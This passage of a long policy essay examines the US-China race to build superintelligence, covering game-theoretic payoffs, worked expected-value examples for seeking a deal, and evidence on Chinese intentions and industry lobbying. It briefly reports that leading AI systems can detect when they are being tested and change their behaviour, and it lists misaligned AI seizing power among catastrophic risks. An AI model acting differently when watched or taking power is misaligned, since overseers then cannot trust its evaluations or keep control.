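Aschenbrenner answers that the United States should offer China a settlement once a lead of one to three years has made American power overwhelming. If AI advances fast enough for such a lead to be decisive, as he expects, Gwern's question becomes a much weaker objection, but Katzke and Futerman's warning about control applies in full. If progress is slower, control is easier, but the winner gains much less.

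Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A rival can stay close by training its own models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. They say leading AI companies are generally thought to score two or three on a five-point security scale, where only a five means protection against the best-resourced state spies. They concede that AI that keeps finding better ways to train AI could still produce a very large lead.

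After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, even Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether a world in which only the US and its allies had the best AI would last. He thought it was at least possible that they could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

A student of international relations, replying to Amodei and Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought they had confused national security with international security. A country that seeks supremacy gives others a reason to unite against it, so it can gain an advantage over its rival and still make the world more dangerous for everyone, itself included. The critic also doubted that technology decides most wars, since governments usually fight with limited means for limited aims. The US had better weapons than the Taliban in every category and still left Afghanistan in 2021. Afghanistan is a poor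 guide to a technology that might disarm a nuclear power, but it supports Gwern's point that a country can have the means to win and be unwilling to use them.

Katzke and Futerman think American democracy might not survive even if the United States builds superintelligence first, controls it and avoids a war. The company, project leader or group of security officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that America had over China. They might use it well, but nobody could make them. A fast, secret project would also give Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand. This objection applies to the argument for a democratic lead, not to chip controls as such.

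Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment would remove only one of the dangers. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AI could seize power, or a small group could use aligned AI to do so. A country that feared losing could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could wear down societies until they collapse. And people could lose control one decision at a time. Technical alignment research addresses the first danger. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race doesn't make these much faster to build.

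### What if China races anyway?

This leaves open what the US should do if China intends to build superintelligence regardless. The reader of *The Hopium Wars* who compared loss of control with endless authoritarian rule suspected that Amodei put the chance of such rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. The reader put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe from AI itself at 5 to 25 per cent. On figures like these, beating China looks more urgent than preventing an AI catastrophe.

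Another reader pointed out that the two dangers aren't independent, because a dictator can use superintelligence to rule for ever only if it obeys him:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

People who agree that a controllable superintelligence would probably lead to permanent dictatorship can still disagree about how much to fear dictatorship, because some of them don't expect anyone to control the superintelligence. Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy even for someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely than extinction. The US and China could both keep developing AI they can control, and nuclear deterrence would still stop either from conquering the other.

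Tegmark calls this alternative the tool AI strategy. Governments would let companies sell any AI that meets national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could show that it was controllable. He expects the US and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, since neither government wants a company to build something that will overthrow it. The two would then share an interest in imposing the rules on everyone else.

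Readers objected that Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so the strategy amounts to building only safe AI and leaves open how to tell what is safe. They also saw enforcement as a weakness, because a government could impose strict standards on consumer products while its armed forces worked on AGI in secret. One reader expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring AGI within reach of small data centres, and then of home computers, in about ten years. This reader didn't believe governments would inspect each other's military sites and eventually confiscate powerful personal computers, as enforcement would require.

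A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark whether anything would make him accept an entente. Akash mostly agreed with Tegmark, and thought the US should avoid making a race more likely and try in good faith for an agreement that both sides can verify. But Akash raised a hypothetical case in which compelling evidence, much better than anything available in 2024, showed that China's leaders had refused to cooperate and wanted AGI as quickly as possible. The US could then try to get there first, or give up and hope that China changed course.

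Tegmark rejected Akash's premise instead of choosing. He replied that each country would hold back without an agreement once its leaders understood the danger, and that they hadn't understood it yet because of a well-funded disinformation campaign. That's a fair response if China's leaders are sure to be persuaded in time, but Tegmark offered little reason to be confident that they will be.

Another reader replied that a government might knowingly accept some chance of an uncontrollable AGI if the alternative was the other side taking over. A further comment argued that if the US was highly confident that China would race whatever happened, racing could be the best choice for the US even if an AI takeover was highly likely. There was also a warning that trying to frighten governments into stopping could backfire. Some people expect to be able to study AGI safely in a laboratory before releasing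 it, and the more dangerous they think it is, the more they will want one to study before their enemies have one. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which is a reason to distrust that plan.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how strong the incentive to race is. Suppose the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the US doesn't. Suppose also that the US considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as loss of control. It will then build superintelligence, because 10 per cent is less than 20, even though doing so endangers all of humanity. By the same arithmetic, it will hold back once it believes the chance of China going ahead is below 10 per cent. A reliable way to check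 what China is doing could therefore change the US decision without changing anyone's values.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists would compare what a country gains in each of the four possible situations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then lower the payoff when both sides race, to reflect the risks. Katzke and Futerman propose a different game, which they call a trust dilemma. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

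| Situation | The case for racing | The same, with the risks added | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

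Adding the risks doesn't change this. When both countries race, each now gets only 1, but that is still more than the 0 it would get by holding back while the other races. Each therefore has the same reason to race, and both end up worse off. So the danger of a race doesn't by itself show that racing is against a country's interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their further arguments that the prize for racing alone is smaller than it looks and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

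In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, since 10 is more than 2. It races only if it expects the rival to race. The problem is then convincing each side that the other is keeping its word, and inspections and binding commitments could help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

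Which game describes the real situation depends on whether a country would be better off as the only one racing than if nobody raced. A government that expects to control its superintelligence will say yes, and so faces a prisoner's dilemma. One that expects to lose control, start a war or fall to a coup at home will say no. Katzke and Futerman think a well-informed government would say no, but their numbers are based on that judgement, so they can't prove it.

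### How likely must a deal be?

A government that tries for an agreement can rarely be sure of getting one, and it may lose part of its lead if the attempt fails. The worked example below shows how likely an agreement must be to justify trying. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Let victory by one's own side be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. A country that races has an 80 per cent chance of finishing ahead of its rival. Whoever is ahead, there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the rival wins and there is no catastrophe, the result is worth 0.3. Racing is then worth

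0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.602.

Now suppose the country seeks a deal. A successful deal cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, and a world shared with the rival is worth 0.9, so success is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the deal fails the race goes on, but the country has lost time and its chance of winning has dropped to 60 per cent. Failure is worth

0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.504.

Trying for a deal therefore risks losing 0.098 for a chance of gaining 0.208. It is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.098 ÷ (0.098 + 0.208), or about 32 per cent.

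The next table shows the chance of success a deal needs as the risk of catastrophe and the value of a rival's victory vary. It assumes that a successful deal cuts the risk to a third of what it would be in a race.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Rival's victory worth 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | Worth 0.3 | Worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 66% | 87% |
| 10% | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 30% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
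| 60% | 17% | 13% | 8% |

Whether to seek a deal depends mostly on the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 60 per cent should seek a deal even if it is unlikely to succeed, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent should seek one only if it will probably succeed. Much of this disagreement falls within the range that the reader attributed to Amodei, 5 to 25 per cent. If a rival's victory is worth 0.3, the chance of success needed to justify seeking a deal falls from 66 per cent at the bottom of that range to 37 per cent at the top.

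The value of a rival's victory has a smaller and less consistent effect. In the lower two rows, people who find a rival's victory more tolerable can accept worse odds on a deal, because they lose less if it fails. In the upper two rows, they need better odds, because someone with little fear of either outcome has little to gain from a deal.

Tegmark's two camps, the people who want to race safely and the people who don't want to race at all, disagree about when a deal is worth attempting. For someone who cares only about catastrophe, any chance of a deal is worth taking, since a failed attempt leaves the danger unchanged. For someone who cares only about stopping the rival, the attempt needs at least an even chance of success, because success would cut the rival's chance of winning from 20 per cent to zero but failure would double it to 40. Tegmark has also noticed that people who want to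 race safely tend to favour voluntary commitments by AI companies, while those who don't want to race tend to favour binding standards like those for medicines. That would make sense if the two camps differ mainly in how dangerous they think the technology is.

Other assumptions can change the required chance of success just as much. In the original example, if a failed attempt at a deal reduces the chance of winning to 75 per cent instead of 60, the deal needs an 11 per cent chance of success instead of 32. Adding a one-in-ten chance that a race ends in a ruinous war lowers the 32 per cent to 25. The hawks' best argument is that a failed deal could leave a closer race, in which neither side dares to pause for safety. If that raised the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 40 per cent, the deal would need a 45 per cent chance of success.

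The example does not support stopping while the rival carries on. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 30 per cent, stopping is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, about a third of the value of racing. Restraint by one country is better than racing only if it changes what the other country does, or makes the other's project much safer and its victory much less bad. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on what China would do if the United States held back.

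## Was China racing to build superintelligence?

The case for racing depends on the claim that China will build superintelligence whether or not the United States holds back. In November 2024 that claim appeared to gain official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The trade publication MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations and reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon to help with this one. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

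Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence behind Helberg's statement and published what he found in Obsolete on the day the commission's report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes, and all of them were in passages recommending that the US race to build it. Helberg did not respond to his request for comment. Lovely also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as a model. The commission's staff defined AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" people and as AI that beats the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear which of the two they wanted Congress to fund.

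The errors don't tell us much about China, since someone can muddle product names and still be right about Beijing. The missing evidence matters more, because the commission exists to study China and had every reason to print proof of a Chinese AGI project if it had any. Lovely wrote that he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, later explained to Axios (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This argument for insurance can justify cheap precautions, such as better security at American AI companies, but it would support the same crash programme whether or not China was racing. When the interviewer asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he would rather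 the US government had AGI than the Chinese government, which doesn't address the risk that neither government could control it.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that became a book chapter in 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Lovely. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is specifically denying that China or its companies are seeking a superintelligence that would let China dominate everyone else. China could still want the world's best AI industry, and its companies could still want to beat OpenAI. He also claims, and Transformer repeats, that the fiction could come true because people believe it.

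### What has the Chinese government planned?

Americans who believe in the race often quote the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely points out that the plan's 2030 target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in 2024 money. A commercial forecast he cites puts the 2030 market at $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the US, so the target was slightly ambitious for China but below the forecast for the US. Some AGI forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year, and nobody who expected that would have set such a modest goal. But many people have changed their minds about AGI since 2017, and Chinese officials may have too.

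The newer documents are more useful evidence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into every industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and may be more so in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

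Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He sees the AI+ Initiative as a continuation of this. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, not as a "god-in-a-box". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026) also described officials who were mostly interested in wide domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

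A government would not announce a secret superintelligence project in a five-year plan, so what the Chinese state does with the country's chips is better evidence. It has made no concerted move to bring China's computing power under central control, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led AGI effort. This is probably the critics' strongest evidence, because US export controls have worsened China's shortage of advanced chips, giving it more reason than the US to pool the ones it has.

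The Chinese state spends a lot on AI. According to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report, state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. Private investors in the US put in $285 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese money supports a programme that ranks uses in factories, hospitals and schools ahead of AGI. On a visit to a technology park outside Beijing, Xi praised the state's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. The city government gives companies there free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, a subsidy far smaller than a Manhattan Project. But the state could later use its ability to concentrate resources to pursue AGI.

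Steve Hsu's impressions from visiting China in 2024, which Gwern relayed in his comment in Obsolete, also support the critics. By Gwern's account, Hsu talked to Chinese officials, investors and researchers and found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no appetite for one. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic support from the top. People were quietly confident that if the Americans found anything important, China could catch up a few years later and profit from it. Hsu had talked up Chinese science for years and had long been hawkish on China, so this account was unexpected from him.

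### What do Chinese companies want?

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Helberg's claim is more accurate if "China" means these companies.

Chinese developers have had much less money than OpenAI to build superintelligence. Transformer puts Zhipu's total from its funding rounds and stock market listing at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also had other investors, so the real gap is wider. In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese developers are instead racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and put it into physical machines. He says that limited resources and government policy both push them that way.

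Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international AI governance at Concordia AI, gives a similar explanation. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to put all their resources into scaling up computing power. China's strengths are its factories, its industrial data and its large supply of mid-level technical workers, which suit a strategy of spreading AI widely.

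If Chan and Ng are right, low spending is weak evidence about what the companies want, because it may only show what they can afford. A supporter of export controls could say that the controls were meant to produce this result, and that Chinese companies would race if they could buy the chips. The failure to pool computing power is harder to explain this way.

Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that scaling up language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford says most Chinese discussion lacks the American story in which one laboratory reaches the frontier and opens a new era for humanity.

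This picture changed somewhat in mid-2026, when Chinese companies began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which is supposed to turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. In July, Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), told employees that the company would focus on self-improving AI for the next two years. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Mint as *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

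*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs, a LessWrong writer, has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", by which he means that they expect AGI but haven't accepted that something far more powerful will follow.

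Whether they have accepted it matters to the hawkish argument, because a company that expects AGI and nothing beyond it has no reason to think the winner will take everything. The danger depends less on this, since a company that builds AI that improves itself could end up with a superintelligence it never meant to build.

The government has also become more ambitious. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In September a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the US. It would now be wrong to say that nobody in China is racing, because at least one leading company is working on self-improving AI and the government wants Chinese companies to catch up with America's best.

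There is still no public sign that the Chinese state has made superintelligence its goal. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that China isn't talking or behaving as if it were trying to build it first, "at any rate in public". They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Releasing models this way is odd for anyone hoping to use the technology to dominate rivals, though it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants customers.

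### Could China start later?

One reply is that China's present intentions are a poor guide to its future ones, since a government that now treats AI like electricity could later treat it like the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. Even Gwern, who opposes racing, imagines that if America demonstrated a working AGI, Xi would declare a national emergency and try to build one within a year.

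Beijing's response to Mythos supports the reply. By August, a few months after Anthropic released the model, Z.ai was claiming to have matched it. But Mythos was a working product that could obviously be used against China. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that such American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

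Chinese officials have had longer to think about superintelligence in the abstract, and so far it hasn't set off a race. In September 2024, a safety framework overseen by China's cyberspace regulator could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

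These are the same ideas that persuaded some Americans to race. Chinese officials have responded with safety rules and a drive to catch up. That gives the critics some support, but it is limited. The *Qiushi* article contained no call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Engineers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seems distant, partly because they think they are months or more behind the Americans, so they might feel differently if they caught up.

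The reply also creates a problem for hawks. If an American AGI project would prompt China to start its own, a crash programme would make China start sooner. To justify racing now, a hawk has to believe that China will start whatever the US does, and soon enough that waiting would be dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US decision depended on the chance that China would go ahead. Evidence about Chinese aims should change a government's estimate of that chance, even though it can never reduce the estimate to zero.

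### Could talk of a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the idea of an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The mechanism works like this:

1. American officials describe AI as a race for dominance and restrict China's access to chips.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that the US wants to hold China down, and worry about what it would do with a lead.
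3. They put more money and political effort into AI.
4. Americans take this as proof that China was racing all along, and speed up.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Each country takes steps to protect itself, the other sees those steps as a threat, and both end up less safe.

How far the process goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the US always overestimates Chinese spending on AGI by $100 billion a year, and that each country raises its own spending by half of any increase it believes the other has made. The US adds $50 billion, so China adds $25 billion. The US responds with another $12.5 billion, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. China ends up spending about $33 billion more than it would have, a third of what the Americans imagined. If each side reacts with a share *r* of the other's increase, where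 *r* is less than 1, the real Chinese increase in billions of dollars is

100 × *r*² ÷ (1 − *r*²).

At *r* = 0.9 this comes to $426 billion. Once *r* is above about 0.71, the real increase is larger than the original mistake. So a false belief in a race can lead to a modest rise in spending or to a bigger race than the one feared. A shortage of chips and money would keep China's reaction weaker than its leaders might like.

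In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked the US to keep its chip controls. CNA reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, while the Global Times called them a "Cold War playbook". The editorials are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because state newspapers have their own reasons to attack chip controls. But if the leaders agree with the newspapers, they now see hostility even in a proposal to slow down.

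After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the administration was looking at tightening export controls. In this last step, a Chinese success became an argument for tighter controls, which critics say provoke China.

The third step is the hardest to establish. A critic would have to show that Chinese policy changed after the October 2022 controls, that it moved towards AGI, and that American words or restrictions caused the change. The timing makes this difficult, because ChatGPT came out a month after the controls. Any government might have taken more interest in AI after that. Much of China's AI investment also began years earlier. The signs worth looking for, and the record up to November 2026, are these:

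| Sign of a state race to superintelligence | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Leaders make AGI or superintelligence a national goal | The Five-Year Plan promises to "explore" general AI; the AI+ Initiative omits AGI |
| The state pools scarce chips for one project | No concerted move |
| Companies keep their best models secret | They increasingly promote open-weight models |
| Developers pursue self-improving AI | Z.ai does so openly |
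| Officials blame US policy for a change of course | Xi criticises chip restrictions and wants a self-sufficient AI industry |

The evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy is strongest for chips and self-sufficiency, and much weaker for superintelligence. Z.ai's project is the most worrying development, but Tang presents self-improvement as the way to AGI, and no reports on the project show that he started it because of American rhetoric.

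American technology may have influenced China more than American rhetoric did. Arbel and Tokson note that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Similarly, after Anthropic built Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. If American companies had made the same models without mentioning China, Chinese companies would probably still have tried to copy them. That supports the argument against racing, but it also means that changing the rhetoric alone would have achieved little.

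Timing is also a problem for the critics. They argue that China wasn't racing and that hawkish policy would make it race. But the controls had been in force for four years by October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues still found that China didn't seem to be racing to superintelligence. Either the policy takes longer to have that effect or China has reacted only weakly. And if the newer projects do show that a race has begun, the critics can no longer call it a fiction, even if they were right when they first said so. Rendall and colleagues are more careful, saying that China may yet feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed.

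### The missile gap

Lovely compares the AI race to the missile gap. In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the US had dozens. Lovely sees a parallel in the "compute gap" that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned of in November 2024.

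The comparison fits the commission's report well because officials made an alarming claim about a rival, offered no evidence for it and used it to ask for a huge programme. It also shows that a false claim can affect policy for years, because a build-up tends to continue after the original reason for it has gone.

The missile gap comparison fits the wider argument less well. Better intelligence could settle the missile gap because it was a claim about how many weapons existed, but photographs can't show whether a government intends to build superintelligence. The Soviet Union also clearly wanted missiles, whereas critics of the AI race doubt that the Chinese government wants superintelligence at all. And the politicians who warned of a missile gap in the 1950s said America was behind. Most of today's hawks say it is ahead and must stay there, so showing that China trails doesn't prove them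 wrong.

By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A critic of the hawkish turn could say that the American build-up provoked the Soviet one, while a hawk could say that the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway and that the warning was only early. It is hard to say how much the false alarm contributed, because the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis also spurred the Soviet leaders on.

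## Did safety arguments give cover to those who wanted to race?

If the Chinese state wasn't racing to build superintelligence, the Americans who believed it was must have got the idea somewhere else. Some critics blame the AI safety community. They describe three steps:

1. Safety writers argued that AGI was close and that the first country to build it might dominate all the others.
2. Officials concluded that the United States had to be first.
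3. Companies told the officials that safety rules would slow America down and let China win.

On this account, the people who most wanted AI companies to be careful gave them their best excuse to race. The charge holds only if all three steps happened and the third depended on the first. That dependence is hard to show, because companies have always had reasons to dislike regulation, and anyone in Washington can bring up China.

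### What did officials take from safety writers?

The link between safety writers and officials is clearest in the Biden administration. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would have a lasting advantage. AI safety researchers had discussed all three for years. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, examined how the first project to succeed might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency.

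But Bostrom was mainly worried that the machine itself would end up with the advantage. An official who remembers the advantage and forgets that danger has a case for racing that Bostrom never made. Safety writers can fairly complain about this, but their critics can answer that it was predictable, since national security officials are paid to worry about rivals and were likely to act on the part of the argument about rivals.

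Biden's policy doesn't fit well with the idea that safety arguments gave cover to those who wanted to race. His administration restricted chip exports to China, but it also regulated American companies. His 2023 executive order compelled them to share safety test results with the government before releasing models above a certain capability threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). So the administration that had listened most to safety writers wanted both to stay ahead of China and to supervise the companies.

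Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then defended the revocation by saying that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies".

### Who used the argument, and what did they want?

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the tech industry used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Hashim edits Transformer, so the Transformer article based on the paper isn't an independent check on it.

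The article covers 2017 to 2026 and compares what companies, investors and officials said about China with what they were asking for. This kind of evidence can show who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but it is much weaker at showing that the argument changed anyone's mind.

The table lists some of the main cases.

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted | What they said was at stake |
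|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions in government funding | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Freedom to innovate, for example in facial recognition | Chinese competitors worked under different rules |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of California's bill SB 1047 | China would take the lead on AI |
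| 2025 | OpenAI, to the Trump administration | More data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules | Democratic AI had to prevail over authoritarian AI |
| 2025 | The super PAC Leading the Future | Candidates friendly to the AI industry | China could gain "global AI superiority" |
| 2026 | Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, to Trump | No 90-day government review of new models | American companies would lose speed against Chinese ones |

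Only Altman's appeal clearly depends on AGI. In the others, the threat is that China will overtake America in an important technology, which a listener can believe without having heard of superintelligence.

Zuckerberg's testimony is good evidence that companies didn't need to learn this argument from safety advocates. He was answering senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and he warned that restrictions would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". He had nothing to gain from talking about AGI, and he testified three years before the hawkish turn began.

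Altman's approach to the intelligence officials came even earlier, but it helps the defence less. He was asking for money to build AGI, and OpenAI had grown partly out of the same fears about AI as the safety community. Altman therefore used an idea from AI safety to ask for help in a race, much as the critics describe. His appeal doesn't seem to have worked well, since one official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch".

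Military suppliers made a similar argument about China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, and that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting would win. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the department in 2022. The Pentagon had wanted closer ties with technology companies since at least 2019, when the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions in asking for their help, so the companies were lobbying customers who already wanted to buy.

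The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, found in its 2019 report that the loudest proponents of arms-race talk about AI came mostly from the tech industry and the defence establishment. At that time, the best-known AI safety papers on the subject were warning against such talk.

The companies may also have presented their competition with each other as a competition with China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, says the existing race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the US. A company can more easily ask Congress for help against China than against another American company. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

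Some of the people using the argument probably believe it, as Transformer acknowledges. The argument may also matter less than its frequent use suggests. Samm Sacks, who studies China's technology policy at the think tank New America, describes an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. In a Brookings discussion, a speaker named Edelman said that the race doesn't drive most US policy, and that people dwell on it because it is simple. If he is right, some of these policies would have gone ahead with a different justification.

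### California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first US proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Many safety advocates supported it. Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In an earlier essay against safety regulation, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

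Safety writers don't seem to have given Andreessen cover. He was arguing against them, and he presented China as the danger to worry about instead of the risks they warned about. Critics could reply that this argument was more persuasive because some safety advocates were also calling a Chinese victory a catastrophe. That may be true, but his argument did not depend on their other claim, that AGI was close.

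Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, explaining publicly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. That may not have been his real reason, but it doesn't support the view that fear of China led to the veto.

While some other companies fought SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Newsom in a letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A few weeks later he published his essay on the entente strategy. His belief that democracies should lead in AI didn't make him oppose the leading safety bill of the year.

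### The AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every policy proposal. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, get government agencies to use more AI and relax copyright limits on training data. Google also described a global competition and wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

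The copyright request is the most revealing. Whether OpenAI must pay to train on novels and newspapers is an old kind of dispute between an industry and its suppliers, but calling it part of the contest with China makes the publishers' claim look like a threat to national security. A more recent AI Now Institute analysis finds the same logic in the companies' talk of reaching AGI before China does, which makes any restraint on them look unpatriotic, like trying to block the Apollo programme.

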